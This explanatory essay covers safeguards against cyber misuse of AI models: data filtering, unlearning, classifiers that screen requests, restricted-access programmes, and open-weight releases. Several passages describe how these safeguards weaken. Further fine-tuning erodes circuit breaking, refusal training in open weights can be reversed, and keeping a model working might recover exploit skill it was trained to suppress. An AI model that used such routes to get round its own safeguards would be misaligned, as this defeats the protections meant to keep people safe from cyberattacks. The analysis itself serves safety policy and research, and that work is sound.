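Outsiders know little about how much the leading companies filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model it released openly that year. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies could certainly do this kind of filtering, but are too secretive for anyone to know whether they do.

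### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. It is attractive because the developer does not have to repeat pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a leading method that trains the model further so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing but harmless text does not.

Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and made it harder for a model to use a hazardous passage supplied to it. But its effect wore off quickly when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no biological aim. A customer who adapted such a model to a harmless business task could therefore weaken the safeguard by accident. The hazardous knowledge presumably remained in the model, so a low WMDP score after unlearning may mean only that the knowledge no longer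 appears in the model's answers.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, though no combination withstood both further training and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology by adding rewritten papers to the training data. This often raised scores on the questions about hazardous knowledge, perhaps because the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

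### Removing a skill instead of facts

Both filtering studies dealt mainly with facts, and neither tested whether a filtered model could exploit software. A developer could remove published exploits and articles about security from the training data. But exploiting a program also takes general debugging skills, and a model without them would be a poor programmer. To limit wireless attacks, the developer would also have to consider removing the Wi-Fi standards, but anyone who builds a router needs them, and an agent could look them up anyway.

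Leaving out specific cyber training did not prevent Claude Opus 5 from becoming much better at writing exploits than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", though this wording has some of the same ambiguity as the company's statement about Mythos Preview. With its safeguards off, Opus 5 produced working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on Firefox, about six times as many as Opus 4.8, which produced 22.

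Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, succeeded 221 times in the same test. In another test, on open-source software, the two models caused at least a crash on similar shares of targets, 79.4% for Opus 5 and about 80% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 took complete control of only four targets, while Mythos 5 took complete control of 13. Finding flaws and exploiting them are therefore partly separate skills. A developer may be able to limit some of a model's skill at exploiting flaws by not training for it, while the model's ability to find them improves along with its general coding.

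Anthropic also tried to limit Claude Opus 4.7's offensive cyber capabilities directly during training, according to a blog post by jcmunera. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a short description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. The post attributes this gap to Anthropic's efforts. However, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it revised the older Opus 4.6's score to 73.8%, so this skill hardly changed between the two Opus models.

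Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Opus 4.6, which suggests Anthropic's training may have reduced exploit skill specifically. But Opus 4.7 also gave up much sooner, so the training may have changed its persistence more than its capability. If so, someone who found a way to keep the model working might recover part of the skill.

### Screening requests

Screening leaves the capability in the model and tries to block harmful uses of it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built classifiers that monitor the model for three classes of cyber request:

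| Class | Anthropic's reason for the class | Example | Plan for models on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Benign uses are very rare | Developing computer worms | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Some uses are benign, but offensive use could do significant harm | Developing exploits | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Benign use is frequent, with some potential for harm | Detecting vulnerabilities | No general block announced |

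Anthropic had already vetted the partners who received Mythos Preview, so it did not block any of these classes for them. It needed a finer division for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with additional safeguards for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. In describing those safeguards, Anthropic splits the lowest class into low-risk dual use and benign use.

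Penetration testing falls under high-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that it differs from an attack only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore expects Fable 5 to block such work for everyone until the company can better identify legitimate users. General network administration and firewall setup count as benign. The office owner in the earlier example could use Fable 5 to configure the Wi-Fi network securely, but the consultant could not use it to test whether the configuration worked.

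The classifiers also block some requests from the two lower classes as a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harmful requests but wrongly blocks more legitimate ones, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Wrongly blocking a request does less harm than it would with a plain refusal, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers detect cyber use. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. This arrangement works only if the developer has an older model that is useful but not too dangerous.

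Published figures on wrongly blocked work are scarce. In his review *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than the earlier ones. On FrontierBench, the trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%. Anthropic uses FrontierBench to measure capabilities, not misuse, so most of these triggers were probably false alarms. Even a 5% rate would be a nuisance for someone with a lot of work. If each task carried that risk independently, someone with ten tasks would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption.

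Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Anthropic allows all users of Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, the form that a computer runs. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often do not. The company reports that Opus 5 blocks significantly less defensive work than Fable 5 and catches nearly as many harmful requests. It used a language model to decide which sampled sessions were defensive, so the comparison depends partly on that model's judgement. Anthropic kept the rule for Fable 5.1, which followed in September.

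The distinction between source code and compiled programs works less well for wireless devices. A manufacturer can have Opus 5 check its own router's source code, but a hospital or small company that bought the router has only the compiled firmware, which the classifiers block Opus 5 from searching.

Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. This is a sensible way to limit uplift, because blocking a search that another model can do mostly inconveniences defenders. But the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and the threshold changes whenever another developer releases a better model.

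### Restricting access

Checking who the user is gives the developer information that the request lacks. Suppose that 90% of the legitimate testers in the opening example can prove who they are and what work they do, and that 5% of the attackers can fool the check. The developer then accepts 8,910 testers and five attackers, and turns away 990 testers and 95 attackers. Attackers make up one in 100 applicants but only about one in 1,800 of the people accepted. The check still shuts out the 990 testers who cannot prove their case, probably including many who work alone or for small firms.

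Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Mythos Preview meant to help the chosen partners secure their own systems. OpenAI has made similar choices with its trusted access programme and its limited release of GPT-6 Astra's cyber features. The main argument for such programmes is that defenders get time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Choosing large software makers first also helps because one repair to a common browser or operating system can protect a very large number of people who never use the AI model.

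The main objection is that these programmes favour large organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, gives some support to this view. Its three tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals, including independent researchers and maintainers of open-source projects, can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth, while existing Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for current models.

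The consultant would also have to apply separately to use the model on a customer's systems, because approval covers security work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but they could exclude competent defenders in countries that Anthropic or the US government does not trust.

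Anthropic has reduced the disadvantage somewhat. It aims to answer applications within seven business days, and anyone can use its general models to look for flaws in their own source code. The remaining disadvantage matters most for work that resembles an attack, such as penetration tests of wireless networks.

### Whether defenders can use the time

An attacker may need only one exploitable flaw, while a defender with the same skill has to find as many as possible, repair them, and get the repairs onto people's devices. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and its maintainers use a model to find and repair 18 before attackers obtain a similar one. If the attackers have an independent 50% chance of finding each of the remaining two, they still have a 75% chance of finding at least one. The true chance may be lower, because a similar model would tend to miss the same flaws.

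Repairs seem to take much longer than discovery. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company knew of fixes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities its models had found in open-source projects. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other vulnerabilities without Anthropic knowing. Even so, a longer head start would help less if maintainers cannot keep up with the reports.

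A published patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview's success with recent Firefox patches is an example. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but many routers and household devices go for years without an update or never get one, so a published patch can put them in more danger. This is one reason Anthropic blocks the automatic production of exploits while allowing much of the search for vulnerabilities.

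Anthropic defends that search by citing a long-held view in the security community that defenders gain more than attackers when vulnerabilities are found and disclosed responsibly. This is plausible for well-maintained software but less certain for wireless firmware, where the person who finds a flaw often cannot fix it and the manufacturer may no longer support the product.

### Open-weight models

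Restricted access gives defenders time only until someone outside the programme has an equally capable model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

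On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which a Chinese company released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks. But on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even at its release. The estimate of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek trailed in long attacks. But the institute thinks it slightly underestimated both open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

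A lag of four to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement would put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. But the institute warns that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A later test gave some reason to doubt that they will. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. They also found that its safeguards did not block exploit development.

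Releasing a model's weights affects each safeguard differently. The developer can no longer screen requests to copies that people run on their own computers, ban users, or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training. Filtering the training data offers more lasting protection because the model never learned the hazardous material. Filtering is therefore promising for hazardous biology in open-weight models, but filtering out software exploitation would require removing much of the data that makes the model good at programming.

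These risks have to be weighed against the benefits of open-weight models. According to the AI Security Institute, an organisation can run such a model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a specific task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Hospitals and banks may have good reasons to keep their network details from an outside company. Open models also allow safety research that requires access to the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released theirs so that others could study the effects of filtering.

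Lower cost is another advantage. One run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from low prices too, but a small defender that cannot qualify for or afford a restricted programme may have no other way to test its own network.

How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already obtain. If another open-weight model of similar skill exists, withholding a new one does little to stop attackers and leaves defenders with one fewer model to use. If the new model would be the first to write reliable exploits, releasing it gives that skill to everyone permanently. The developer could then offer the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights, so that defenders can search their software for flaws first. For wireless devices, the delay would have to be long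 enough for manufacturers to fix the firmware and for owners to install the update.
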